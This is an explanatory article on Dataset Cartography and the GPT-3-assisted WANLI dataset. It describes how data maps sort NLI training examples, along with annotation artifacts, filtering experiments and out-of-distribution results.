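# Dataset Cartography and WANLI: Yejin Choi and colleagues on data quality and robustness

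## What problem with training data did the two papers set out to solve?

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) and *WANLI* (2022) both respond to a fault in large datasets. People who write examples by the thousand fall into habits, and a model can learn those habits instead of the task. *Dataset Cartography*, by Swabha Swayamdipta, Roy Schwartz and colleagues, introduced a method for sorting training examples by how a model's predictions on them change during training. *WANLI*, by Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, used that method to build a new dataset, with the language model GPT-3 writing examples and paid workers checking and labelling them. Yejin Choi, of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is the last author of both papers, and Noah A. Smith also worked on both.

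### The task and the people who wrote the data

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", because the second sentence must be true if the first is. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may or may not be puppies and there may or may not be a stick.

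Before 2015, the hand-labelled datasets for natural language inference were too small for neural networks, often with fewer than a thousand examples. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced a much larger one, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They hired about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read the caption of a photograph without seeing the photograph, then wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs of sentences.

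Photo captions cover a narrow range of situations, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the process with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone conversations. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 392,702 training examples and later became the starting point for WANLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used both datasets as benchmarks for large language models.

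The labels are fairly sound. When four further workers relabelled a sample of each dataset, individual labels matched the majority label 89.0% of the time for SNLI and 88.7% for MultiNLI. The examples lacked variety, however. Only 387 people wrote MultiNLI, an average of over a thousand sentences each, and the work was very unevenly spread. Figures from Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, imply that a single worker wrote almost a tenth of the examples they studied. Someone writing false sentences at that rate soon finds a shortcut. Liu and colleagues list a few in a slide presentation of their work, such as replacing a specific word with a general one, adding a plausible adjective and, for contradictions, "Just negate it!"

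Geva and colleagues tested whether models were learning the personal style of the workers who wrote the most examples. Telling the model who had written each example raised its accuracy on MultiNLI from 82.9% to 84.5%, so style carries some information. But adding some of a previously excluded worker's examples to the training set barely changed accuracy on that worker's other MultiNLI examples. The same step added 10 to 20 points on two question-answering datasets. In MultiNLI, a habit that many workers share is therefore a more likely problem than personal style. Such a habit will appear in both training and test data no matter who wrote which sentence.

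### What the hypothesis gives away

An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern in a dataset that lets a model predict the label without the intended reasoning. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for such patterns by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to a second sentence, the premise, so the hypothesis alone should reveal nothing about the label. They also used a crude classifier, fastText, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs.

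It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres found in the training data and 52.3% on other genres, where the same guessing strategy would have scored about 35%. The fair measure of the leak is the margin over guessing, which was about 33 points on SNLI and 17 to 19 on MultiNLI.

The words that gave away the label matched the annotators' shortcuts. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction, as did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, and modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "popular" to neutral. Length was also a clue, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tended to be longer than entailed ones. Gururangan and colleagues traced part of this pattern to the instructions,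 whose sample answer for entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors". No single word was very frequent. The labels leaked through many small habits, which makes the problem hard to fix by hand.

Stronger models use the same clues. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reported that versions of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, also did well on SNLI and MultiNLI when given only the hypothesis, but did poorly on a new dataset whose writers had tried to fool existing models.

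A model that sees both sentences does not necessarily use such a clue. Gururangan and colleagues argued that models do. They split the test sets into examples that fastText had got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), and the best of three full NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy part of MultiNLI and 64.1% on the hard part. The gap suggests that models use the clues, though examples without giveaway words may also be inherently harder. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports contrary evidence. BERT and RoBERTa, trained on full pairs and then tested with the premise deleted, fell to about 35% on MultiNLI, no better than guessing. But the models had never seen inputs without a premise in training, so this failure is weak evidence of how they handle an intact pair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that later work disputes how much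 such artifacts threaten robustness.

### How a classifier learns from labelled examples

BERT and RoBERTa learn in two stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict missing words in a large body of ordinary text. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of one task. For each pair of sentences, the output layer gives a probability for each of the three labels, and the model predicts the label with the highest probability.

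Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which for a single example is

$$-\log p(y^* \mid x),$$

where x is the pair of sentences, y* is the label recorded in the dataset and p is the probability that the model gives to that label. The loss is near zero when the probability is near one, and it grows steeply as the probability approaches zero. One full pass over the dataset is an epoch. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for five epochs on MultiNLI and six on SNLI, with the examples in a new random order each time.

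The probability of the recorded label can therefore change from one epoch to the next. For the dogs and the couch, the probability of "contradiction" might be 0.6 after the first epoch and stay above 0.95 from the second. For another pair, it might swing between 0.3 and 0.8 until training ends. A final accuracy score can count both as correct, whereas a data map shows the difference by plotting each example by the average and spread of these probabilities.

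The loss also falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the recorded label, whatever the reason. A model can lower it by relating the two sentences or by relying on the word "never".

### High scores that fail on new tests

An in-distribution test comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same patterns and cannot reveal whether a model depends on them. That requires an out-of-distribution test, collected independently. Both papers measure robustness by accuracy on such tests. Changing only the subject matter is not enough. MultiNLI has a second test set from genres absent in training, but the same workers wrote it in response to the same kind of prompt. A leading model of the time scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones.

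McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS that exposes the problem. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, and targets three rules of thumb that often give the right answer but aren't valid. The first is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The second assumes this only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the third only when it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its examples and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%, and then ran it on HANS. HANS has two possible answers, entailment or not, so chance is 50%.

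| Rule of thumb | A pair that breaks it | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Grammatical unit | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

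BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, and its accuracy was 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Human workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of example, so they evidently weren't following the rules.

There are good reasons to blame the data for much of this. Other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, and McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that support the same-words rule but only 261 that contradict it. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. But the new examples used the same templates as the test, so that figure overstates the improvement. When they held some templates back from training, BERT handled some unfamiliar constructions and failed completely on others.

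Stronger pretraining can also close part of the gap between in-distribution and HANS accuracy, without any change to the dataset. BERT's results in the table average about 55%. Liu and colleagues later fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on the same MultiNLI data and got 78% on HANS as a whole and 90% in-distribution.

### Filtering out the easy examples

Adding examples by hand works only for faults that somebody has already noticed. Choi's group had tried to remove unnoticed faults automatically with AFLite, an algorithm introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), a paper on a dataset of commonsense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues then applied it to SNLI, MultiNLI and other datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

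AFLite removes examples that are too predictable. It fine-tunes RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, sets that tenth aside, and uses the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. It then randomly splits the remaining data many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and using it to predict the labels of the other. An example's predictability score is the share of predictions for it that are correct. AFLite deletes the highest-scoring examples, recomputes the scores on what is left, and repeats until few examples exceed a threshold score or the dataset has shrunk to a target size.

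A strict filter setting cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 92,000. RoBERTa reached 92.6% accuracy when trained and tested on the original data, but only 62.6% when both the training and test examples were filtered. The smaller training set explains little of that drop, since training on a random 92,000 examples from the original still gave 88.3%.

The robustness tests used a milder setting that kept 182,000 examples, a third of SNLI. On the HANS examples that break the unbroken-stretch rule, RoBERTa scored 46.3% after training on this filtered set, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random subset of the same size. On most other out-of-distribution tests, the filtered set roughly matched the full one, and on a few it did slightly worse, so filtering helped mainly where shortcuts did the most damage.

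Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen problems with this method two years earlier. A model can still learn something true from an easy example, for instance that a dog is an animal. Deleting examples can also create a new artifact. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Le Bras and colleagues conceded that AFLite may discard examples that are genuinely easy. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

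In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that easy examples add little to final accuracy, but that training on a small set without any could fail outright. This challenged the idea that easy examples are useless. They concluded more broadly that "a shift in focus from quantity to quality of data" could make models more robust. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded from WANLI that "more data might not necessarily be better", especially when most of it is easy to learn.

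Stated that way, the thesis can be tested. It predicts that a smaller, better-chosen dataset will beat a larger one on out-of-distribution tests when the model stays the same. The chosen set should also beat a random set of the same size; otherwise, the selection didn't help. The advantage must also extend to tests that don't resemble the added or selected examples, where HANS-style additions gave only mixed results.

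## How does a data map sort training examples, and what did the first experiments find?

To build a data map, Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tune a model on the whole dataset as usual and, for each epoch, save the probability it gives to each example's recorded label. After six epochs, each example has six probabilities, and two numbers that summarize them determine its place on the map. This takes one training run, whereas AFLite needs many rounds of training.

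### Confidence, variability and correctness

For example i, let p(e) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label in epoch e, and let E be the number of epochs. Confidence is the average of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i(e), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_i(e)-\hat{\mu}_i\bigr)^2}.$$

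Confidence is measured for the recorded label, so it is low when the model gives another label a high probability. Correctness is the share of epochs in which the recorded label gets the highest probability. It is a coarser measure, with only seven possible values over six epochs.

Three invented examples show how the numbers behave.

| Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1 to 6 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
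|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Hard-to-learn |

The easy example has a correctness of 1 and the hard one a correctness of 0. The ambiguous example has a correctness of either 3/6 or 4/6, depending on the probabilities of the other labels. The model is right at 0.8 and 0.9 and wrong at 0.2 and 0.3, but with three labels, 0.4 may or may not be the highest probability.

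Neither confidence nor variability depends on the order of the epochs. The ambiguous example would have landed on the same spot if its probabilities had risen steadily, from 0.2 through 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.9. So "ambiguous" covers both examples that a model learns late and examples on which it keeps changing its answer.

### The shape of the map

The map plots confidence on the vertical axis and variability on the horizontal. Easy-to-learn examples lie at the top left, hard-to-learn ones at the bottom left and ambiguous ones towards the right. The points typically form a curve that bulges to the right in the middle.

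Part of that shape is plain arithmetic. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself, and the average of the squares is never larger than the average. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Hence

$$\hat{\sigma}_i^2 = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i(e)^2 - \hat{\mu}_i^2 \;\le\; \hat{\mu}_i - \hat{\mu}_i^2 = \hat{\mu}_i(1-\hat{\mu}_i).$$

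Every point must therefore fall inside a half-circle of radius 0.5. An example with a confidence of 0.96 can't have a variability above about 0.20, and an example reaches the maximum of 0.5 only if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1 in half the epochs and 0 in the others. This limit makes the map narrow at the top and bottom. The map also has few examples with middling confidence at its left edge, but the limit doesn't cause this. An example usually gets a middling average because its probability moved a long way during training.

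The regions have no sharp borders. Swayamdipta and colleagues rank examples and take as many as they want from one end, so anyone who needs fixed boundaries has to choose them. For handwritten digits, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) defined hard examples as those with confidence below 0.3 and variability below 0.125 in one case and 0.1 in the other. It set the cut-offs by hand so that each region would hold enough images.

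A data map also depends on the model used to make it. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) made one for MultiNLI with TinyBERT, which has only 4 million parameters and reaches 67% accuracy on that dataset. A stronger model gets many more examples right, so some examples that are hard for TinyBERT must be easy for RoBERTa-large.

### Training on a third of the data

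Swayamdipta and colleagues next used the map to choose training data. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of RoBERTa-large on the third of a dataset's examples with the highest variability, then compared it with models trained on the whole dataset and on a random third, to control for size.

The clearest figures come from WinoGrande, a set of puzzles in which the model chooses which of two candidates fills a gap in a sentence, as in "Ann lent Beth an umbrella because _ had two". The out-of-distribution test was the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older set of similar puzzles that experts wrote. The model trained on the ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on WSC, compared with 86.0% for the model trained on the full dataset and 85.6% for the one trained on the random third.

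Those gaps are small. WSC has 424 test items in this experiment, so the gain over the full dataset is about seven more correct answers, and the gain over the random third is eight or nine. With a test of that size, chance in the choice of items alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gain over the full dataset. The random third scored only 0.4 points below the full dataset, so most of the data added very little on this test, and a selection method had to beat random selection by only that much to match the full dataset.

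On the other three datasets, too, training on the ambiguous third gave better out-of-distribution results than training on a random third, with little or no loss in-distribution. SNLI and MultiNLI models were tested out-of-distribution on a natural language inference diagnostic that experts had built around particular linguistic phenomena. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and its out-of-distribution test came from Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to the text. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the published scores are the best of three random seeds. This need not favour the ambiguous examples, since every condition had three seeds, but it hides how much the scores varied between runs. The agreement across four datasets is better evidence than any one of these margins.

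To explain why such examples might help, Liu and colleagues point to later findings that ambiguous examples contain fewer spurious correlations and that exceptions to a dataset's shortcuts take more epochs to learn. For example, if "never" usually signals a contradiction, the model soon gives the correct label a high probability when a contradiction contains the word. When an entailment contains "never", the correct label gets a low probability until the model learns to use more than that word, and the later rise gives the example high variability. The third of the training set with the highest variability would therefore contain more of the examples for which the shortcut fails. This explanation is plausible, but the selection experiment did not test it.

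### Why easy examples still matter

On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large needed some easy-to-learn examples as well as ambiguous ones when the training set was small. When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the ambiguous subset to 17% of the data or less, the model failed to learn the task at all. Training worked again when they replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn examples, which is roughly 700 of WinoGrande's about 40,000 training examples.

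Fine-tuning can fail in this way for reasons unrelated to data maps. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, studied runs that ended no better than always guessing the most common label. In those runs the loss barely moved, and the gradients, which determine how each parameter changes, shrank almost to zero in the lower layers. Failed runs of RoBERTa and BERT showed the same pattern. Researchers had usually blamed small datasets, so Mosbach and colleagues trained BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks, with 25 random seeds. Many more runs failed than with the full data. But when they trained for as many steps as the full dataset would have required, no runs failed on two of the tasks and only one failed on the third.

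A 17% subset gives about a sixth of the usual steps per epoch, which probably left RoBERTa-large close to failure already. But too few steps can't be the whole explanation, because the repaired subset was the same size, and so had the same number of steps, but a different mix of examples. Easy examples offer a consistent pattern that lowers the loss from the start, while a set of only examples the model struggled with offers little to begin from. Swayamdipta and colleagues likewise concluded that easy examples matter more for optimization, the process of getting training to work, than for what the model finally learns. Mosbach and colleagues' results leave open whether longer training would also have made training work on the purely ambiguous subset.

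### Finding wrong labels

Examples that a model never learns may have the wrong label. To check, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of the training examples in WinoGrande and trained again. Confidence on the flipped examples fell to a low level. A simple classifier could then learn to separate flipped examples from the rest using only confidence.

Artificial errors of this kind are easy to catch. Most examples in a large dataset are easy, so a randomly flipped label usually conflicts with what the model has learned from the other examples. Real errors tend to be subtler, so applying the method to the original labels was a more informative test. The method flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 in SNLI.

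The researchers re-annotated samples of flagged and unflagged examples themselves, and found problems with the labels much more often in the flagged ones. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples had a label problem, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

The WinoGrande figures don't match the paper's description of drawing 50 examples from each predicted class. Only 31 examples had been flagged, and neither 67% nor 13% is a possible share of 50 examples judged once each. Both percentages would fit samples of 30, while the SNLI percentages fit samples of 50.

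The classifier's flags were reliable, but it seems to have missed most of the bad labels. If 4% of SNLI's roughly 535,000 unflagged examples had bad labels, that would be about 21,000 errors, compared with some 11,000 among the flagged examples. At 13%, WinoGrande's unflagged examples would include about 5,000 errors, compared with roughly 20 among the flagged ones. These projections are very rough, since the 4% comes from just two examples out of 50. But missing so many errors would help explain why removing the flagged examples barely changed accuracy on WinoGrande.

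Low confidence also can't distinguish a mistake from a label that a reasonable person might defend. *VariErr NLI* (2024) built a dataset for this distinction by having annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations were valid. Existing automatic error detectors did substantially worse on it than people or GPT models.

### Why a hard third still trains well

A model trained on the hard-to-learn third of WinoGrande also did well. This is mostly compatible with the finding that hard examples often have wrong labels, because the flagged examples would be only a small share of that third. It has more than 13,000 examples, so the 31 flagged ones would make up about 0.2%. A third of SNLI is more than 180,000 examples, so the 15,000 flagged there would make up at most about 8%.

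The "hard" third is also broader than its name implies. In the code that Swayamdipta and colleagues released, hard-to-learn examples are those with the lowest confidence, whatever their variability. Because most of a dataset is easy, its least confident third extends well beyond the corner of the map where the model is always wrong. The invented example with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.9 could easily qualify as both hard and ambiguous. The two subsets can share many examples, so one would expect similar results from both.

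Some examples in the hard-to-learn region are correctly labelled and instructive. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 MultiNLI pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with great certainty. It had labelled 46% of them contradictions, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negative word, and 51% entailments, mostly when the two sentences shared many words. In one pair, the text asks what explains the inconsistencies in a book and continues "Nothing can explain" them. The recorded label is entailment, but the negative word led TinyBERT to predict contradiction. The 10,000 clearest cases of confident error fell in the hard-to-learn region when Sanh and colleagues placed them on a data map. At least for a weak model, that region contains both mislabelled pairs and exceptions to these shortcuts, and confidence alone does not separate them.

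### Human disagreement and model uncertainty

Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the map with examples that several people had labelled, and found that human agreement tracked confidence rather than variability. Examples on which people disagreed tended to have lower average probabilities, but those probabilities did not necessarily vary much during training. High-variability examples are called "ambiguous", but people would not necessarily read them in different ways. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) later found the same link between confidence and agreement on three datasets of subjective judgements, with models trained on the majority vote.

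Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, supply a mathematical reason to expect this. They treat the model after each epoch as one of several possible models and split the total uncertainty about an example into two parts:

$$\hat{\mu}_i(1-\hat{\mu}_i) = \hat{\sigma}_i^2 + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i(e)\bigl(1-p_i(e)\bigr).$$

The first part, variability squared, measures how much the models' predictions differ from one another, and more data can reduce it. The second measures how uncertain each model's own prediction is, and Seedat and colleagues take it to reflect uncertainty in the data itself. If a model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.5 in every epoch, the second part is as large as it can be, but variability is zero, so the data map does not count the example as ambiguous. A sentence pair that divides human readers evenly could produce this pattern.

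Seedat and colleagues regard this as a flaw and use the second part in place of variability. On tables of medical records, their version placed examples more consistently across different models. The patients it labels "ambiguous" have similar records but different outcomes, and removing them from the training data improved results on patients from another country. The two methods pick out different examples, so this result does not contradict the 2020 selection experiment. Advice about "ambiguous" data therefore depends on which measure is used.

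### Stability and cost

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so a map could change from run to run. Swayamdipta and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 or more between maps made with different random seeds, which suggests that the overall picture is stable. The positions of individual examples are less reliable, since at a correlation of 0.75 one run accounts for only about 56% of the variance in another.

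Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured how such noise affects selection. They trained 40 copies of an image classifier and computed a range of difficulty scores, including average loss and average accuracy over training, which are closely related to confidence. Hard examples generally varied more between runs than easy ones. Even when they averaged each score over five runs, two such averages placed 5% to 20% of the examples in different halves of the dataset. A standard data map uses a single run, so it should be even less reliable. This noise matters little for selecting a useful third of a dataset, but it matters a good deal for judging whether a particular label is wrong.

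Selection also saves no computation the first time, because the map requires a full training run on the whole dataset. Retraining on a third of the data adds roughly a third more computation if the number of epochs stays the same. The method is worthwhile only when the smaller set produces a better model or is reused for many later runs. Swayamdipta and colleagues released the RoBERTa-large coordinates of every training example in all four datasets so that others could skip the first step.

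## How was WANLI made, and what did models gain from it?

GPT-3 wrote the examples in WANLI (Worker-and-AI NLI), which people then judged. Liu and colleagues divided the work this way because, they argue, people's knowledge of language is largely subconscious, so they find it easier to judge an inference than to invent many varied ones. GPT-3 imitated patterns identified using a data map of MultiNLI.

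### Choosing patterns to copy

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and took the quarter of examples in each label with the highest variability as seeds, 98,176 in total. One seed was an entailment pair with the premise "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" and the hypothesis "Each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect".

For each seed, they found the four most similar MultiNLI examples with the same label. They measured similarity using RoBERTa-large, which turns each sentence pair into a vector (a list of numbers) before its output layer picks a label. Two pairs are similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The neighbours of the defect seed are about routes that run at a loss, households that did or did not do something, legal aid in six states and in the other 44, and the seasons when tourist sights are crowded. The topics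 have little in common, but every pair involves an inference from one part of a whole to the rest.

Liu and colleagues cite an explanation by Han and Tsvetkov (2021) for why this works. The output layer has a row of weights for each label, and it scores a label by multiplying that row with h(x). For the recorded label y*, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,[-\log p(y^*\mid x)]}{\partial w_{y^*}} = -\bigl(1-p(y^*\mid x)\bigr)\,h(x).$$

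The bracket affects the size of the update but not its direction. Two examples with the same label and similar lists therefore change the output layer's weights in much the same way. This similarity doesn't guarantee a pattern that a person would recognize, but Liu and colleagues usually found one when they read through the groups. Some groups included a neighbour that didn't fit.

### Writing new pairs with GPT-3

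The prompt listed the five examples, with the seed last, followed by an instruction to write another pair with the same relationship. Each hypothesis was introduced by the word "Implication" in entailment prompts, "Possibility" in neutral prompts, and "Contradiction" in contradiction prompts. From the defect group, GPT-3 produced a pair with the same reasoning on a new subject, with the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

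Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 Curie, the second-largest model that OpenAI then offered, and requested five pairs per seed. Of about 491,000 attempts, 372,404 had the right format. Simple rules then cut the total to 287,241. Nearly all the rejected pairs had a hypothesis identical to the premise. There were 79,278 of these, more than a fifth of the correctly formatted output.

### Filtering pairs that have no label

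The next step was to keep the pairs most likely to be ambiguous for RoBERTa-large. Ordinary variability can't be calculated for a new pair, because it has no recorded label and the model never trained on it. Liu and colleagues instead ran the copies of the model saved after each epoch on the new pair, and calculated what they call estimated max variability:

$$\hat{\sigma}_i^{\max} = \max_{y}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y\mid x_i)-\bar{p}(y\mid x_i)\bigr)^2}.$$

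Here p_e(y | x_i) is the probability of label y after epoch e, and the barred term is its average over the epochs. The score is the largest of the three labels' standard deviations, so computing it doesn't require knowing the correct label. Suppose the probability of entailment for the vacant-seats pair is 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 over five epochs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22. If the standard deviations for neutral and contradiction are 0.15 and 0.07, the pair's score is 0.22.

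Taking the maximum can mislead. If the right label is entailment but the model's predictions shift between neutral and contradiction, the pair gets a high score, even though a data map would place it among the hard-to-learn examples.

To check the estimate, Liu and colleagues held out 1% of MultiNLI, or 3,928 examples, and trained a model on the rest. They then compared the estimates for the held-out examples with their true variability in a model trained on everything. They call the resulting correlation of 0.527 high, but the estimate accounts for only about 28% of the variance in the true values. Some of the mismatch is noise between training runs, since even two data maps made with different random seeds don't agree perfectly. The estimate was good enough for the rough sort the pipeline needed, in which Liu and colleagues kept the top half, 143,619 pairs, with equal numbers from each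 intended label.

### Labelling, revising and paying

Workers on Mechanical Turk reviewed 118,724 of these pairs, two workers to a pair. Each worker could edit the text, then had to choose a label or discard the pair. Of the 300 people who took a qualification test, 69 passed, and 62 contributed to the final dataset. That is far fewer than the 387 who wrote MultiNLI, but a small group reduces variety less when its members aren't writing the sentences from scratch.

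When workers revised pairs, they often simplified them and brought back the old artifacts, so Liu and colleagues accepted a revision only when both workers had made one. Most accepted changes were small, such as correcting "Violence will decline" to "Violence has declined" to match the tense of the premise. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, of which only 3.54% were revised and the rest are as GPT-3 generated them.

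Generating the text cost $677.89. Workers earned $0.12 for each pair they reviewed, so two reviews of each of the 118,724 pairs come to roughly $28,500, about 42 times the cost of generation. This estimate excludes Amazon's fees and payments for careless work that Liu and colleagues discarded. The median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per pair.

### Gains on out-of-distribution tests

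Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on MultiNLI and on WANLI, for five epochs each. Because WANLI is about a quarter of the size, training on it took about a quarter as many steps. They repeated the comparison with T5-base, a smaller model of a different design that had not been used to make WANLI. RoBERTa-large had helped select the seeds and filter the new pairs, so WANLI might have suited that model in particular.

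| Test | RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | RoBERTa-large, WANLI | T5-base, MultiNLI | T5-base, WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics (expert-written) | 68.47 | 72.73 | 60.87 | 64.58 |
| HANS | 78.08 | 89.28 | 76.40 | 86.25 |
| QNLI | 52.69 | 81.40 | 65.49 | 74.66 |
| Winograd NLI (pronoun puzzles) | 56.09 | 67.28 | 50.56 | 51.13 |
| NQ-NLI (answers to search questions) | 62.34 | 64.18 | 61.33 | 63.66 |
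| Adversarial NLI | 32.37 | 41.12 | 30.56 | 38.22 |
| FEVER-NLI (fact checking) | 68.29 | 70.13 | 66.94 | 68.27 |
| BIG-Bench (four entailment tasks) | 64.68 | 85.19 | 58.87 | 76.17 |

WANLI produced the better model on all eight tests, as Liu and colleagues state in their abstract, and the same holds for T5. Some of the gains are slight, such as on Winograd NLI, where T5 got four more answers right out of 706.

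The HANS result is the most persuasive because a change in label proportions doesn't explain it. BERT had failed that test by answering "entailment" almost every time, so training on a smaller share of entailments might have raised the score just by making that answer less likely. WANLI has a larger share than MultiNLI, about 38% compared with a third, so the model must have learned something that helps it tell the two kinds of HANS example apart.

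The largest gain, on QNLI, probably comes from a labeling rule that WANLI shares with that test. QNLI treats a sentence as entailing any question that it answers, and WANLI's guidelines gave workers the same unusual rule, under which "Jane is coming at 6" entails "When is Jane coming?" Training on MultiNLI would not teach a model this rule, and RoBERTa-large trained on it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. WANLI's guidelines also drew on the design of the Diagnostics test. Some of the improvement on both tests may therefore come from learning how their creators assign labels.

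Adversarial NLI favours WANLI for another reason. The test's writers tried to fool models trained partly on MultiNLI, so a MultiNLI model is at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that adversarial tests depend heavily on the models used to build them. The WANLI model's accuracy of 41.12% is also not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

### What mixing the datasets showed

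Adding MultiNLI to WANLI usually made the results worse. Liu and colleagues tried combining the two datasets and also replacing a random part of MultiNLI with WANLI. They write that WANLI alone did better than either mixture, but on FEVER-NLI the mixtures scored 70.79% and 71.14%, against 70.13% for WANLI alone.

The results on two more tests are in doubt because the paper gives two sets of scores for the WANLI model. The second set puts it at 76.81% on QNLI and 75.40% on BIG-Bench, well below the figures in the table above. The mixture that replaced part of MultiNLI scored 77.00% and 76.17%, so by those figures it would narrowly beat WANLI on both. WANLI beats MultiNLI on all eight tests with either set of scores. The stronger claim, that adding MultiNLI to WANLI hurts performance, holds clearly on only five.

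Training on WANLI also worked better than training on most combinations of MultiNLI with other datasets. A mixture of MultiNLI, SNLI and Adversarial NLI, about nine times the size of WANLI, reached 78.65% on HANS and 68.75% on Diagnostics. The exception was again FEVER-NLI, where mixtures that included Adversarial NLI scored about 72%. However, Adversarial NLI and FEVER-NLI are related. They appeared together, and some of the models that the Adversarial NLI writers tried to fool had been trained on FEVER-NLI.

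On MultiNLI's development set, the WANLI model scored about 80%, compared with 90% for the MultiNLI model. Liu and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI scores may not be a reliable sign of ability, given the WANLI model's gains on other tests. But the MultiNLI model also did worse on WANLI's test set, scoring 64.62% compared with the WANLI model's 75.40%. Each model leads by about ten points on its own dataset, as one would expect if the datasets differ in labelling conventions as well as in difficulty. Anyone who needs good results on MultiNLI-like text can combine the datasets, which lowered the MultiNLI score by less than one point.

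### New artifacts for old ones

WANLI reduced but did not eliminate the best-known artifact, which is that a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Liu and colleagues trained fastText on only the hypotheses, using equal numbers of each label and the same amount of data from each dataset. It scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. Random guessing would give 33.3%, so its margin over chance was about half as large on WANLI as on MultiNLI.

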